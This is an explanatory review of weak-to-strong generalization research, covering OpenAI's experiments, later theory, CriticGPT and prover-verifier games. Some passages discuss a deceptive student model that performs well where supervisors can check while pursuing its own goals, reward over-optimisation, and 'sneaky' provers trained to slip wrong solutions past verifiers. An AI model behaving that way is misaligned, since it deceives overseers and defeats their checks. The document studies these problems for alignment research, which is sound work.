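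On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The paper's introduction gives a higher starting point, with GPT-4 typically recovering about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. Burns said in his talk that the supervisor was right about 60% of the time and the student over 80%. The paper's abstract describes the result as close to GPT-3.5's level, while OpenAI's announcement places it between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

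The method helped on about three-quarters of the language tasks, by Burns's estimate. It did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small, and it had little effect or did some harm when supervisor and student were close in size. It also failed on some datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. These failures make sense because reinforcing the student's predictions helps only if they are better than the supervisor's. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, later found weak-to-strong generalization on 21 language datasets but only weak evidence that the confidence loss helped in the much smaller models it used.

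The confidence loss did not work on the ChatGPT preference data. Burns told his audience that the team arguably cared more about this setting, and that good generalization there was still an open problem.

### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

The team also ran a small test of Leike's idea that each generation of AI could align the next, which alignment researchers call bootstrapping. The smallest model labelled data for a somewhat larger model instead of for the largest. The second model then labelled new data for the next one up, and so on to the top. In chess, the chain had three rounds of training, with two intermediate models and 50,000 new puzzles for each round.

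Bootstrapping helped most with the largest students. When a much smaller model supervised students directly, their accuracy levelled off as they got larger, but with bootstrapping it kept rising. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping produced small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modelling.

The researchers thought the difference came from how PGR changed with the gap. Short steps worked much better than long ones only in chess, so replacing one long step with several short ones helped only there. In reward modelling, even a short step recovered less than a fifth of the gap, so the next step had little improvement to build on. For the automated researcher, this means a chain of successors can't make up for a training method that works badly between neighbouring generations.

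### Generative finetuning and other attempts

For reward modelling, the team tried giving the student extra training in predicting the text of the ChatGPT conversations before it saw any weak labels. They did this because base models learn to continue text and may not clearly represent which of two chatbot replies is better. The training text included both good and bad replies but left out the human preferences, so this step did not directly reveal which replies the raters had liked.

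Generative finetuning raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. It also improved models trained on correct labels, so the team finetuned the ceiling model the same way before comparing the two. Otherwise, the higher PGR might only have reflected a better starting model. Some of the replies came from humans or stronger models, so training on them may still have given the student information about what good replies look like.

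With this preparation, PGR reached 30–40% when the researchers also stopped training at the point where the student did best on the correct answers. That was comparable with the other two settings, but the result isn't usable, because choosing the stopping point required the correct answers, which the student was supposed to do without.

Most of the other ideas failed. The team tried keeping only the examples the supervisor was most confident about, between 5% and 20% of each class. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70–80%. Several standard ways of limiting how far finetuning can change a model brought no significant improvement, and neither did averaging the model's weights during training. The team also had the student rephrase each question and penalised it for answering the two versions differently, which did no better. The researchers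 hadn't tuned these methods carefully, so the failures are weak evidence against any one of them.

### How much the students copied

A student that matched its supervisor's answers perfectly would have a PGR of zero, and ordinary training with unlimited data should produce such a student. Weak-to-strong generalization therefore depends on the student partly failing at its training task, which is to reproduce the supervisor's answers. The team wanted to know how that failure came about and whether it would last.

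"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" found that the students' accuracy often rose at first and then fell during training. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the fall began well before the student had gone through the training data once. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises particular training examples, usually after seeing them many times. These students had seen each example at most once by then, so they must have been learning a general pattern in the supervisor's mistakes and applying it to new questions.

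To measure the damage, the researchers compared the student at the end of training with the same student at its best point during training. Its PGR at that point was about 5 points higher in reward modelling and about 15 points higher on the language tasks. In practice, a developer could decide when to stop training only by tracking the student's agreement with the weak labels, and on the language tasks this still left PGR about 10 points below its best. For large gaps between supervisor and student, the shortfall from the best point was about 15 points with ordinary training and only about 5 with the confidence loss, which suggests that the loss works partly by slowing the student's copying of the weak labels.

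The team also measured how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer. In all three settings, this agreement was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and its student agrees with it 80% of the time, they must share wrong answers on at least 10% of the questions. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mainly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. In a few of its best cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the labels it had trained on.

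Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. This surprised the researchers, since a larger model has more capacity to learn any pattern, including errors. They suggested that pretrained models have difficulty reproducing the mistakes of smaller models, at least from limited data. That would help explain the good results on language tasks, but it would also mean those results depend on the kind of mistakes that small models happen to make.

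Artificial tests support this reading. The researchers made sets of labels with the same overall accuracy but different kinds of errors. When they flipped labels at random, the errors had no pattern to learn, and the student was much more accurate than its labels. When they flipped the labels of the longest questions instead, the student quickly learned the rule and began to repeat the errors. A supervisor's error rate is therefore not enough to predict how well its student will do.

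In the most extreme test, the researchers made copying trivial by adding to every question a sentence that gave the supervisor's answer and asked for the student's. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, although in the latter case the student still generalized on several tasks. This seriously limits the main findings, because a superhuman model trained on human writing might be able to predict human mistakes easily. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this possibility when they listed the differences between their setup and the real problem.

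### What the students had already learned

If the supervisor's labels only bring out abilities that the student already has, there should be signs of those abilities inside the network. The team looked for them with linear probes. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that uses the long list of numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes a question. It predicts the answer from a weighted sum of these numbers, without changing the model. If the probe predicts accurately, the model represents the answer in a simple form.

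On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained with correct answers on the base model's final layer was right 72% of the time. Finetuning the whole model on correct answers raised accuracy to 82%. The base model evidently contained much of the information needed for these tasks, but a probe could not extract some of it.

The researchers then finetuned the model on the weak labels before training a probe on correct answers. The probe's accuracy rose to 78%, closing 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%. It was also clearly more accurate than a student trained only on the weak labels. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to find inside the model, even though it led the model to give some wrong ones. Burns and colleagues therefore suggested that developers could finetune on weak labels and then search for the intended concept with a probe. The 78% probe was trained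 on correct answers, so its accuracy indicates what this method might achieve, but developers would still need a way to find the concept without those answers. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, later reported that the effect emerges during pretraining and is stronger in models that represent concepts in this simple form.

Another possible, though less interesting, explanation for the high scores is that the largest models could already do the tasks, and a short instruction might have worked as well as the training. An audience member at Burns's talk raised a version of this, asking whether it would be better to ignore the weak labels. The team had compared the methods on seven language tasks. For most model sizes, asking the model directly worked poorly, with or without five solved examples in the prompt. For the largest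 models, prompting with five correctly solved examples worked nearly as well as full finetuning on many tasks.

When the five examples in the prompt carried the weak supervisor's labels instead, the largest students did about as well as they did after ordinary weak-to-strong training, or better. Finetuning with the confidence loss still generally did better than prompting. So some of the success at the largest sizes came from using tasks that were easy for GPT-4 to recognise. Burns thought there were strong reasons to expect prompting to break down with future models. The paper conjectures that having read similar questions before helps a model more when it is prompted than when it is finetuned.

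### From easy problems to hard ones

In an appendix to the paper, the team tested Leike's hope that training on easy tasks would carry over to hard ones. This problem differs from learning from bad labels because every label can be correct while the hard cases are missing from training.

Chess puzzles were convenient for this because Lichess rates their difficulty by how people do on them. The researchers trained models only on easy puzzles, with maximum ratings between 800 and 1300 Elo, then tested them on puzzles of all levels. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than any they had trained on, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than base models without finetuning, and sometimes slightly worse. The rating is only a rough guide because it reflects how hard the whole puzzle is for a person, while the models had to find only the first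 move.

The language datasets had no such ratings, so the team estimated difficulty by the size of model needed to answer each question reliably. Training on harder questions generally improved accuracy on the full test set, even with the same number of examples and no wrong labels. Large models often did well after training on easy questions alone. The team also had GPT-4 rank questions by difficulty and trained models on the easiest 30% or 50%, which gave better results than its main experiments. But GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, although some of them were easy for small models because they supplied more context. If the ranking was partly wrong, the easy set included some hard questions, and the models had to generalize less than the results suggest.

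## Whether a weak model can stand in for a human supervisor

The weak-to-strong experiments are evidence about superhuman AI only if a small model supervising GPT-4 resembles a person supervising a machine smarter than any person. Burns and colleagues described two differences, or "disanalogies," and warned that both could make their results too optimistic. Other researchers have since raised an objection about deception, developed theory, and tried to reproduce the results on harder tasks.

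### Copying human mistakes

A language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing becomes good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. If people train a superhuman version of it on their own judgements, it can fit those judgements by working out the truth or by working out what a human rater would think. Predicting the rater fits better because it also reproduces the rater's errors. Alignment researchers call a model that learns to do this a human simulator. A superhuman model will probably have a detailed picture of human judgement to copy, a disanalogy with weak-model supervision that Burns and colleagues call imitation saliency.

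OpenAI had not pretrained GPT-4 to imitate the smaller models that supervised it, and the largest students copied the fewest of their supervisors' errors. The experiments may therefore have made it unusually easy to avoid the most worrying failure, in which a student learns to reproduce its supervisor's mistakes. When the team put the supervisor's answer in the prompt, which made copying trivial, the student lost nearly all its advantage over the supervisor.

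The team also ran a more controlled test on SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor was a linear probe trained on only the first part of the list of numbers that a mid-sized model computes for each question. The student was a probe with access to more of the list, so it could match the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra numbers. It did little better than the supervisor. Random errors at the same rate harmed the student much less, as in the team's other artificial tests. Finally, the researchers added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 numbers. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy and no more, because it filtered out the random errors but kept the supervisor's own.

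Human raters make both random and systematic errors. A tired rater who clicks the wrong button makes a nearly random error, but when raters all prefer confident answers, their errors follow a pattern that a model can learn. On this evidence, a student model would ignore the random errors and adopt the shared biases, which are the harder problem for anyone supervising a superhuman system.

Small models may also fail in ways peculiar to language models. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICL*, sorted models' wrong answers to mathematics questions by type of failure and found a very similar distribution for Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini assigned the types, so biases in its classifications may account for some of the similarity. OpenAI's supervisor and student models also came from a single family. If the same pattern held there, each student learned from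 a teacher prone to the same kinds of mistakes as the student, while a human teacher would probably be prone to others. It's hard to tell whether that made OpenAI's results look better or worse.

### Skills the model had already read about

The other disanalogy is pretraining leakage. GPT-4 had probably already read text much like the test questions, whereas a future system might acquire an ability that no human text demonstrates, for instance through reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues expected such abilities to be harder to bring out.

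The researchers' partial answer was the image experiment with AlexNet as supervisor, in which the two students recovered 58% and 42% of their gaps. The students' networks had been trained with DINO, a method that uses no labels, so they had never been given human category labels for images. The researchers froze these networks and trained only a linear classifier on top, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 ImageNet photographs, then tested the result on another 10,000.

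This is good evidence that weak labels can elicit knowledge from a model even when its training data included no examples of people using that knowledge. But the knowledge was about which objects appear in a photograph, and a network that has learned to tell pictures apart may already group pictures of dogs together. Whether a piece of code serves its user's interests is much less visible. The experiment also does not address the problem of imitation, since nothing in DINO's training had prepared it to predict AlexNet's mistakes.

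### Honest mistakes and deceptive students

A small model mislabels a question because it lacks the knowledge to answer it correctly. The students in these experiments were base models with no apparent reason to withhold correct answers. A superhuman student might have such a reason, and it could answer well wherever its supervisors can check while pursuing its own goals elsewhere.

Burns and colleagues put deception by the strong model outside the scope of their method. Their plan assumed that a pretrained base model would be highly intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so would not start out deceptive. Developers would use its abilities to build an aligned system, which might then act on goals. Burns and colleagues did not consider the assumption about the base model valid by default. In an experiment, a deceptive student's performance gap recovered (PGR) would drop on the questions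 where it held back, but only researchers with the correct answers could see the drop.

*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) tests a narrower version of the worry. It compares a student trained towards one alignment target with a student that also has a conflicting target. The second student will usually do worse on the original target, a loss that the paper calls the conflict tax. The experiment sorts cases by what each model knows to find out where the loss falls. The weak supervisor could notice a loss on cases it knows. The paper classes the student's errors on cases that only the student knows as weak-to-strong deception. It concludes in its subtitle that strong models "may deceive" weak ones.

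The measurement is useful because it tests for errors in cases the supervisor can't judge, but the experiment's design doesn't show that these errors are deception. A conflicting target could do the most damage where the supervisor's labels carry the least information, even if the student isn't planning anything. A student that did have a plan might also behave well in a test like this one.

### Two ways to outdo a teacher

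*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives conditions under which a student must do better than the labels it learns from. It distinguishes pseudolabel correction, where the student correctly labels examples its teacher got wrong, from coverage expansion, where the student correctly labels examples its teacher left unlabelled.

In their running example, the task is to tell whether a film review is positive. The teacher is a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", labels it negative if "incredible" appears less often, and gives no label if the two counts are equal. A student that only counts words can match this rule perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words, and learn nothing else. A student that works from a pretrained model's representation of meaning can't separate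 the two words from their context so easily. If it copies a wrong label on one review, it will tend to get similar reviews wrong, including many that the teacher labelled correctly.

To state this precisely, take all the examples with the correct label *i* that the teacher labelled. Call the ones it got right *G* and the ones it got wrong *B*, and let α be its error rate on them, which must be below one-half. Each example also has neighbours, such as its paraphrases. Lang and colleagues need three conditions:

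- **Robustness:** the student gives most examples the same label as their neighbours.
- **Expansion:** take any group *U* of examples in *G* that the student robustly gets right. If *U* makes up more than a share *q* of *G*, its neighbours must make up a large share of *B*: P(N(*U*) | *B*) > *c* · P(*U* | *G*). N(*U*) means the neighbours of *U*, and *c* measures how strongly right answers spread.
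- **Fit:** the share of examples where the student disagrees with the teacher or isn't robust is at most (1 − α + 3*c*α)/4.

The theorem also needs *q* to be below ¾(1 − 2α). For a student that is robust everywhere, it then gives

student's error ≤ disagreement with teacher + α(1 − 3*c*/2)

The bound guarantees that the student improves on the teacher when the disagreement is smaller than 3*c*α/2. Examples where the student isn't robust add another term to the bound. The main theorem requires a robust student to treat every neighbour alike, but Lang and colleagues also proved a version in which it only has to treat most of them alike.

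They tested the theory on IMDb film reviews, using a paraphrasing model and GPT-4 to produce neighbours. The student errors below are the worst from five training runs.

| Reviews the teacher labelled | Measured *c* | Teacher's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student model corrected errors by its teacher on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the teacher on positive ones. The theory allowed for both results, which makes the check more convincing than if the student had done better on both. However, finding the group with the weakest expansion is computationally intractable, so the measured values of *c* come from a search that could have missed groups with weaker expansion.

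Coverage expansion requires a similar link between unlabelled and labelled examples. Large groups of unlabelled examples must have enough neighbours in *G*, the examples the teacher labelled correctly, and a suitable proportion in *B*, the examples it labelled wrongly. If *T* is the set of unlabelled examples whose correct label is *i*, and N(*U*) is the set of neighbours of a group *U*, then any large enough *U* that the student robustly gets wrong must satisfy P(N(*U*) | *G*) > *c* · P(*U* | *T*). A matching condition links the groups the student gets right to *B*. The student must also fit the teacher's labels well enough and be robust on most of *T*. On reviews the rule had left unlabelled, the student's error was at most 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones.

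Leike's hope of training a model on work that people can check, and having the behaviour carry over to work they can't, depends on something like this. Under the theory, the model must treat the uncheckable work as very similar to the checkable work. A film review without the word "incredible" is very similar to many reviews that contain it, but a new kind of attack on a computer system may have no close match among the work people can check.

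### Gain and disagreement

A different theorem measures the improvement itself. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied regression, where a model predicts a number such as a score. Write *y* for the correct function, *w* for the supervisor and *s* for the student, and let d(*f*, *g*) be the average squared difference between two functions' predictions. Their result is

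d(*s*, *y*) ≤ d(*w*, *y*) − d(*s*, *w*)

The student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the amount the student disagrees with the supervisor, a quantity called the misfit.

Suppose two essays make the same argument in different words and both deserve 6 points out of 10, but the weak supervisor gives them 9 and 5. The strong student has learned during pretraining that wording makes no difference, so it has to give both the same score, and the closest it can come to 9 and 5 is 7 for each.

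| | First essay | Second essay | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct score | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Weak supervisor | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Strong student | 7 | 7 | 1 |

The average squared difference between student and supervisor is 4, and so is the student's gain. Geometrically, the student picks the point nearest to the supervisor's answers among all those it can give. The correct answer is also one of those points, so the line from the supervisor's point to the student's meets the line from the student's point to the correct answer at a right angle or wider. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

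The proof relies on four assumptions:

- The measure of error is the squared difference.
- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, which means that a blend of any two of them is also one it can learn. This holds when developers train only a model's last linear layer.
- The correct function is in that set.
- Training finds the best possible fit to the supervisor over the whole range of data.

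Charikar and colleagues relaxed the last two assumptions in a second theorem, which adds error terms. These terms shrink as the student's best possible fit to the truth improves and as the number of labelled examples grows. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain was close to the misfit.

The result in the essay example depends on its assumptions. A student able to score each essay separately would reproduce the supervisor's 9 and 5 and be no more accurate. If the supervisor gave both essays 9, the student would too, because it can represent that mistake. And if the essays deserved 9 and 5, the student's two 7s would be less accurate than the supervisor's scores, although its disagreement with the supervisor would still be 4.

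The last case matters for oversight. Developers can measure disagreement without knowing any correct answers, so they might be able to use the theorem to estimate a superhuman model's improvement over its supervisors, but only if they knew that the model could learn the correct answer. They can't determine that from the disagreement alone. The convexity assumption also doesn't generally hold for entire networks, which OpenAI finetuned in its main experiments.

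Two papers from early 2025 extended the result to other measures of error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) covers a broad family of these, including the cross-entropy loss used in classification. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved a version for KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They still assumed convexity and, in the main version, that the student can represent the correct function.

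Yao and colleagues also proved that, in classification, the student's error can differ from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between them. Training reduces this disagreement, so it also reduces how much the student can improve on the supervisor. The researchers tested this on preference data about harmless replies, with GPT-2-Base as the supervisor, which was right 90.95% of the time. As they trained the much larger GPT-2-XL for more passes through the weak labels, its accuracy eventually fell below the supervisor's.

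More data would not fix this by itself. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses a regression setting where both the base model and the weak labels are biased. Training the base model on the labels mixes the two biases, so the resulting model generally doesn't approach the correct function however much data there is, even if it outperforms its weak supervisor.

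### Written reasoning and longer tasks

Most of OpenAI's tasks asked for a yes-or-no judgement. Later researchers tried tasks where the student has to write out a solution. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, had small Qwen models write step-by-step solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and finetuned larger models on them. For the ceiling, they used the same large model after reinforcement learning, instead of training it on correct labels. These are the results on the MATH benchmark for a student with 7 billion parameters:

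| Training | Student's score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 60.2% |
| Solutions from a 0.5-billion teacher (32.2%) | 52.0% |
| Only its solutions with correct answers | 69.2% |
| Solutions from a 1.5-billion teacher (59.0%) | 71.2% |
| Only its solutions with correct answers | 79.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% |

Even with wrong solutions included, the larger teacher's solutions raised the student well above both the teacher and its own starting point, which shows weak-to-strong generalization on a generative task. The paper's headline figure, a recovery of about 94% of the gap, comes from a run in which the researchers kept only solutions with correct answers, which requires an answer key. Without an answer key, the student recovered about 58% of the gap.

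With the smallest teacher and no filtering, training made the student worse. The run still had a recovery score of 41%, for the same reason that chess students in OpenAI's experiments could get worse and still have a positive PGR. A developer who looked only at the recovery score would have called this run a partial success.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a null result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using DeepSeek models. When the models answered without written reasoning, the teacher scored 14.6%, the student 13.64% and the ceiling model 30.93%, so the student recovered none of the gap between teacher and ceiling. With written reasoning, the student scored 75.2% against the teacher's 74.8% and a ceiling of 80.36%, recovering only about 7% of the gap. On the harder MATH problems, the student recovered about 36% with written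 reasoning and again fell below its teacher without it. The paper gives identical teacher and ceiling scores for the two datasets when the models answered without written reasoning, which may be a copying error, so the two failures shouldn't count as independent.

The effect also appears in interactive tasks, where a model takes a series of actions. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned from a weaker model's recorded attempts and consistently earned more reward than the weaker model. The researchers then arranged the attempts as a tree and searched it for the best combination of steps. The strong model trained on the results outperformed even a copy that had ordinary supervised training. Because the search improved the training data, the strong model's own generalization accounts for only part of this gain.

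*SwS* (2025) improves the student in nearly the opposite way to the one the misfit theorem describes. A generally weaker teacher supplied answers to new mathematics problems, and the student learned from them by reinforcement learning. Before training, a filter removed the problems where student and teacher consistently disagreed. This protects the student from wrong labels, but it also removes the cases where the student could have correctly rejected its teacher's answer. On the remaining problems, the teacher is reliable and the student struggles. The method is useful in practice, but because the teacher is better at those problems, the result is little evidence about supervisors who are worse at everything.

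### Reward models on unfamiliar data

Reward modelling had given the worst results in the original paper, even though the test data came from the same mixture as the training data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the test data differs from the training data. They used three collections of human preferences about helpful replies and three about harmless ones. Teachers with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters learned from correct labels in one collection, then labelled the rest of its training data for students with 8 billion. They tested each student on the collection it was trained on and, without further training, on the other two in the same category.

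Students' gains over their teachers on one dataset often failed to carry over to another. A Qwen student trained in the ordinary way on Anthropic's harmlessness data was 1.48 percentage points more accurate than its teacher on that data, but only 0.52 points more accurate on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. A different Qwen student, trained with a confidence loss on PKU-SafeRLHF, had a PGR of 1,537.5%, so the gap between its teacher and the ceiling model must have been tiny. Its transfer score on Anthropic's data was −0.39 points. This score is the student's lead over its teacher on the new dataset, minus any ground it lost on the old one.

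Le and colleagues suspected that training on weak labels pulls the student's internal representation towards the quirks of one dataset and away from the broader understanding it gained in pretraining. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalises the student when its internal representation of a reply drifts too far from the copy's. ANCHOR was the best method, or tied for best, in 41 of 60 comparisons, which supports their explanation. But one student trained with ANCHOR was still 2.61 points less accurate than its teacher on new data.

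### Training a chatbot against the reward model

PGR measures accuracy on replies already collected. In RLHF, a reward model's task is harder, because the chatbot keeps producing new replies and training favours the ones that score highest. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one unusual kind of reply that makes up a thousandth of the test set. The error hardly affects its accuracy, but if the chatbot produces such a reply during training, it may end up producing them constantly.

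Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a review, reproduces a chart by Gao and colleagues that tracks two scores during training, one from the reward model used to train the chatbot and the other from a separate reference model. The scores diverge, and the gap shows how far the chatbot has exploited the reward model's quirks instead of getting better at what its designers wanted. One common defence is to use several reward models and distrust replies on which they disagree. This would help less with weak-to-strong students that had all learned the same mistake from the same supervisor.

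Burns and colleagues did not optimise a chatbot against their reward models, and they listed it as an open question whether a reward model with high PGR would remain reliable if they did. Le and colleagues also measured only accuracy, so there is no good reason to assume that a high PGR would hold up under optimisation. The transfer failures are a reason to doubt it, because optimisation also moves a chatbot's replies away from the data that the reward model learned from.

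Reinforcement learning on other imperfect rewards gives some indirect evidence. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained Llama models with 3 billion parameters on very little data, on rewards that were sometimes wrong, or on rewards based on a majority vote among the model's own answers. The base model failed to generalize in most of these conditions. It learned substantially only after further pretraining on 52 billion tokens (word fragments) and finetuning on explicit reasoning. When the finetuning examples left out the reasoning, it still failed on scarce data and majority votes, despite the same pretraining. These rewards judged final answers and did not come from a weak-to-strong reward model, but the results suggest that whether a model can learn from a flawed reward depends heavily on what it learned beforehand.

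### What PGR leaves out, and the case for measuring it

Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much of a strong model's existing skill emerges when it is trained on poor labels. An aligned model must also keep using its skills as people intend, even when training rewards something slightly different, when nobody can check its work, and when it could gain by doing otherwise. A strong model could reach a PGR of 100% on ethics questions and still have no tendency to act on its answers.

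Burns and colleagues proposed that developers elicit a few skills useful for alignment from a model, such as telling whether a statement is true, whether code contains a backdoor or whether an action endangers people. If the elicited judgement were robust enough, developers could turn it into a reward model and train other systems against it. If it were fragile, people could still consult it by hand as an "oracle", which would put much less optimisation pressure on it. The proposal treats giving a model good intentions as partly a matter of eliciting knowledge, which PGR can measure. It works only if the base model isn't already deceptive and the judgement stays reliable however people use it.

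The gap between supervisor and student might not need to be enormous either. The team assumed that the first models able to automate alignment research would be only moderately superhuman. For example, it suggested a gap of at most four orders of magnitude in effective computing power, while the experiments covered seven. That makes the size of the gap less worrying, but human errors still differ from model errors.

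The main defence of the setup is that the alternatives in 2023 were worse. Earlier alignment research had mostly dealt with theory and toy problems, or with people supervising models less capable than themselves. Replacing the person with a small model gave researchers a score to improve on any task with known answers, without paying human raters. Burns and colleagues argued that this removed one important disanalogy from earlier work, and they wanted later researchers to list the remaining assumptions and vary them to see which results changed. They also proposed the practical milestone of getting GPT-4 to follow instructions well with only GPT-3-level supervision.

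Using a weak model as the supervisor lets researchers measure the result, which is a good reason to run the experiments, but it doesn't make a high performance gap recovered (PGR) evidence of safety. Other setups also allow measurement. In sandwiching, non-experts supervise a model on a subject where experts can check the outcome. This keeps real human mistakes in the experiment, but it is slower and more expensive, and it works only where such experts exist.

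Burns and colleagues suggested combining the two approaches by having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models. If the results resembled those from small-model supervisors, the difference between human and machine errors would look less serious. GPT-4 would still have been trained on a great deal of adult writing about the same questions.

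## The team's other research

In the weak-to-strong experiments, the researchers assumed the supervisor would make mistakes and tried to limit their effects. Some of their colleagues tried to reduce the mistakes, with one group training models to point out errors to human raters and another training models to write answers that are easier to check. An interpretability group studied the activity inside a model, which supervisors would need to understand if they could no longer trust its answers.

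### A critic for ChatGPT's code

In RLHF, a rater who overlooks a bug in ChatGPT's code rewards the model for writing it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a GPT-4 model to write criticism of such code for the rater to read. They published the work in June 2024 and called the model CriticGPT. The method had four steps:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They described each bug as if they had found it in a code review.
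2. Models wrote several critiques of the altered code, and the same contractors ranked them.
3. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then trained the critic against it with reinforcement learning.
4. For new code, a search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the best.

Contractors inserted the bugs by hand, so they knew of at least one flaw in each program and could see whether a critique mentioned it. This avoided a difficulty in Leike's plan, which required someone to decide which answers were flawed before testing a critic. The researchers also asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs subtler. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

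CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, and contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, they preferred the model's critiques in 63% of cases. The human reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues thought the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the software libraries, but were sure that some people could still do better than the models.

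The critic also invented bugs. A long list of complaints is more likely to include the real problem, but it is also more likely to include a false or trivial one. The search in the last step lets the developer choose a balance by picking the critique with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ · number of passages criticised

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also invent more bugs that aren't there. The researchers tried four settings, which produced between two and five criticised passages on average, and used the one that averaged four in their main version. They didn't know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT, because it was too expensive to collect a separate set of ratings and run RLHF again for each setting.

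Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. They reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did by itself, but their reviews still contained more false complaints than those written without it. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had marked "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, another contractor read the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as heavily. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and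 a persuasive critique could lead a contractor to mark down a good answer.

The team never tested whether ratings made with a critic's help lead to a better code-writing model. McAleese and colleagues assumed they would, but warned that critics could give raters new shared biases. In the weak-to-strong experiments, the errors that student models learned to copy were consistent ones like these. The code samples were also short, and the researchers didn't study bugs spread across many parts of a program. Leike's account of "hard fuzzy tasks" at Anthropic showed that the wider problem was still open in 2026.

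### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, changed how the model writes its answers, whereas a critic helps a rater assess an answer as it stands. They called a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any mistake in it.

They first showed that ordinary training can make a model's solutions harder to follow. They trained a GPT-4 model on grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each question in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

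The remedy, published in July 2024, was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. A helpful prover tries to write a correct solution that the verifier accepts, and a sneaky prover tries to get a wrong one accepted. Each round of training had two phases:

1. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
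2. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning to convince this verifier in whichever role its prompt assigned.

Let *v* be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for other attempts at the same problem in the same role. The reward that worked best was

- *v*, if *v* is positive and the solution fits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky)
- −*v*, if *v* is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role
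- −1, if *v* is zero or negative

A sneaky prover whose solution scores 2 points above average therefore gets a reward of 2 if the answer is wrong and −2 if it is right. An unconvincing solution gets −1 either way. In the next round, the verifier trains on the sneaky prover's most convincing wrong solutions, so the prover has to make subtler errors.

Kirchner and colleagues wanted the final pair of models to satisfy completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. They proved that an ideal version of the game reaches equilibrium exactly when both properties hold, but the proof assumes that the prover can be any possible function. Training real networks doesn't guarantee either property, so they tested the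 verifiers by training new sneaky provers to attack them. In later rounds, these attackers generally took longer to find a trick that worked.

The results depended on the relative size of the two models. Training worked with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller still. When the two were equal in size, the verifier stopped becoming harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow. The researchers suspected that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though poorly chosen training settings might also explain the failures.

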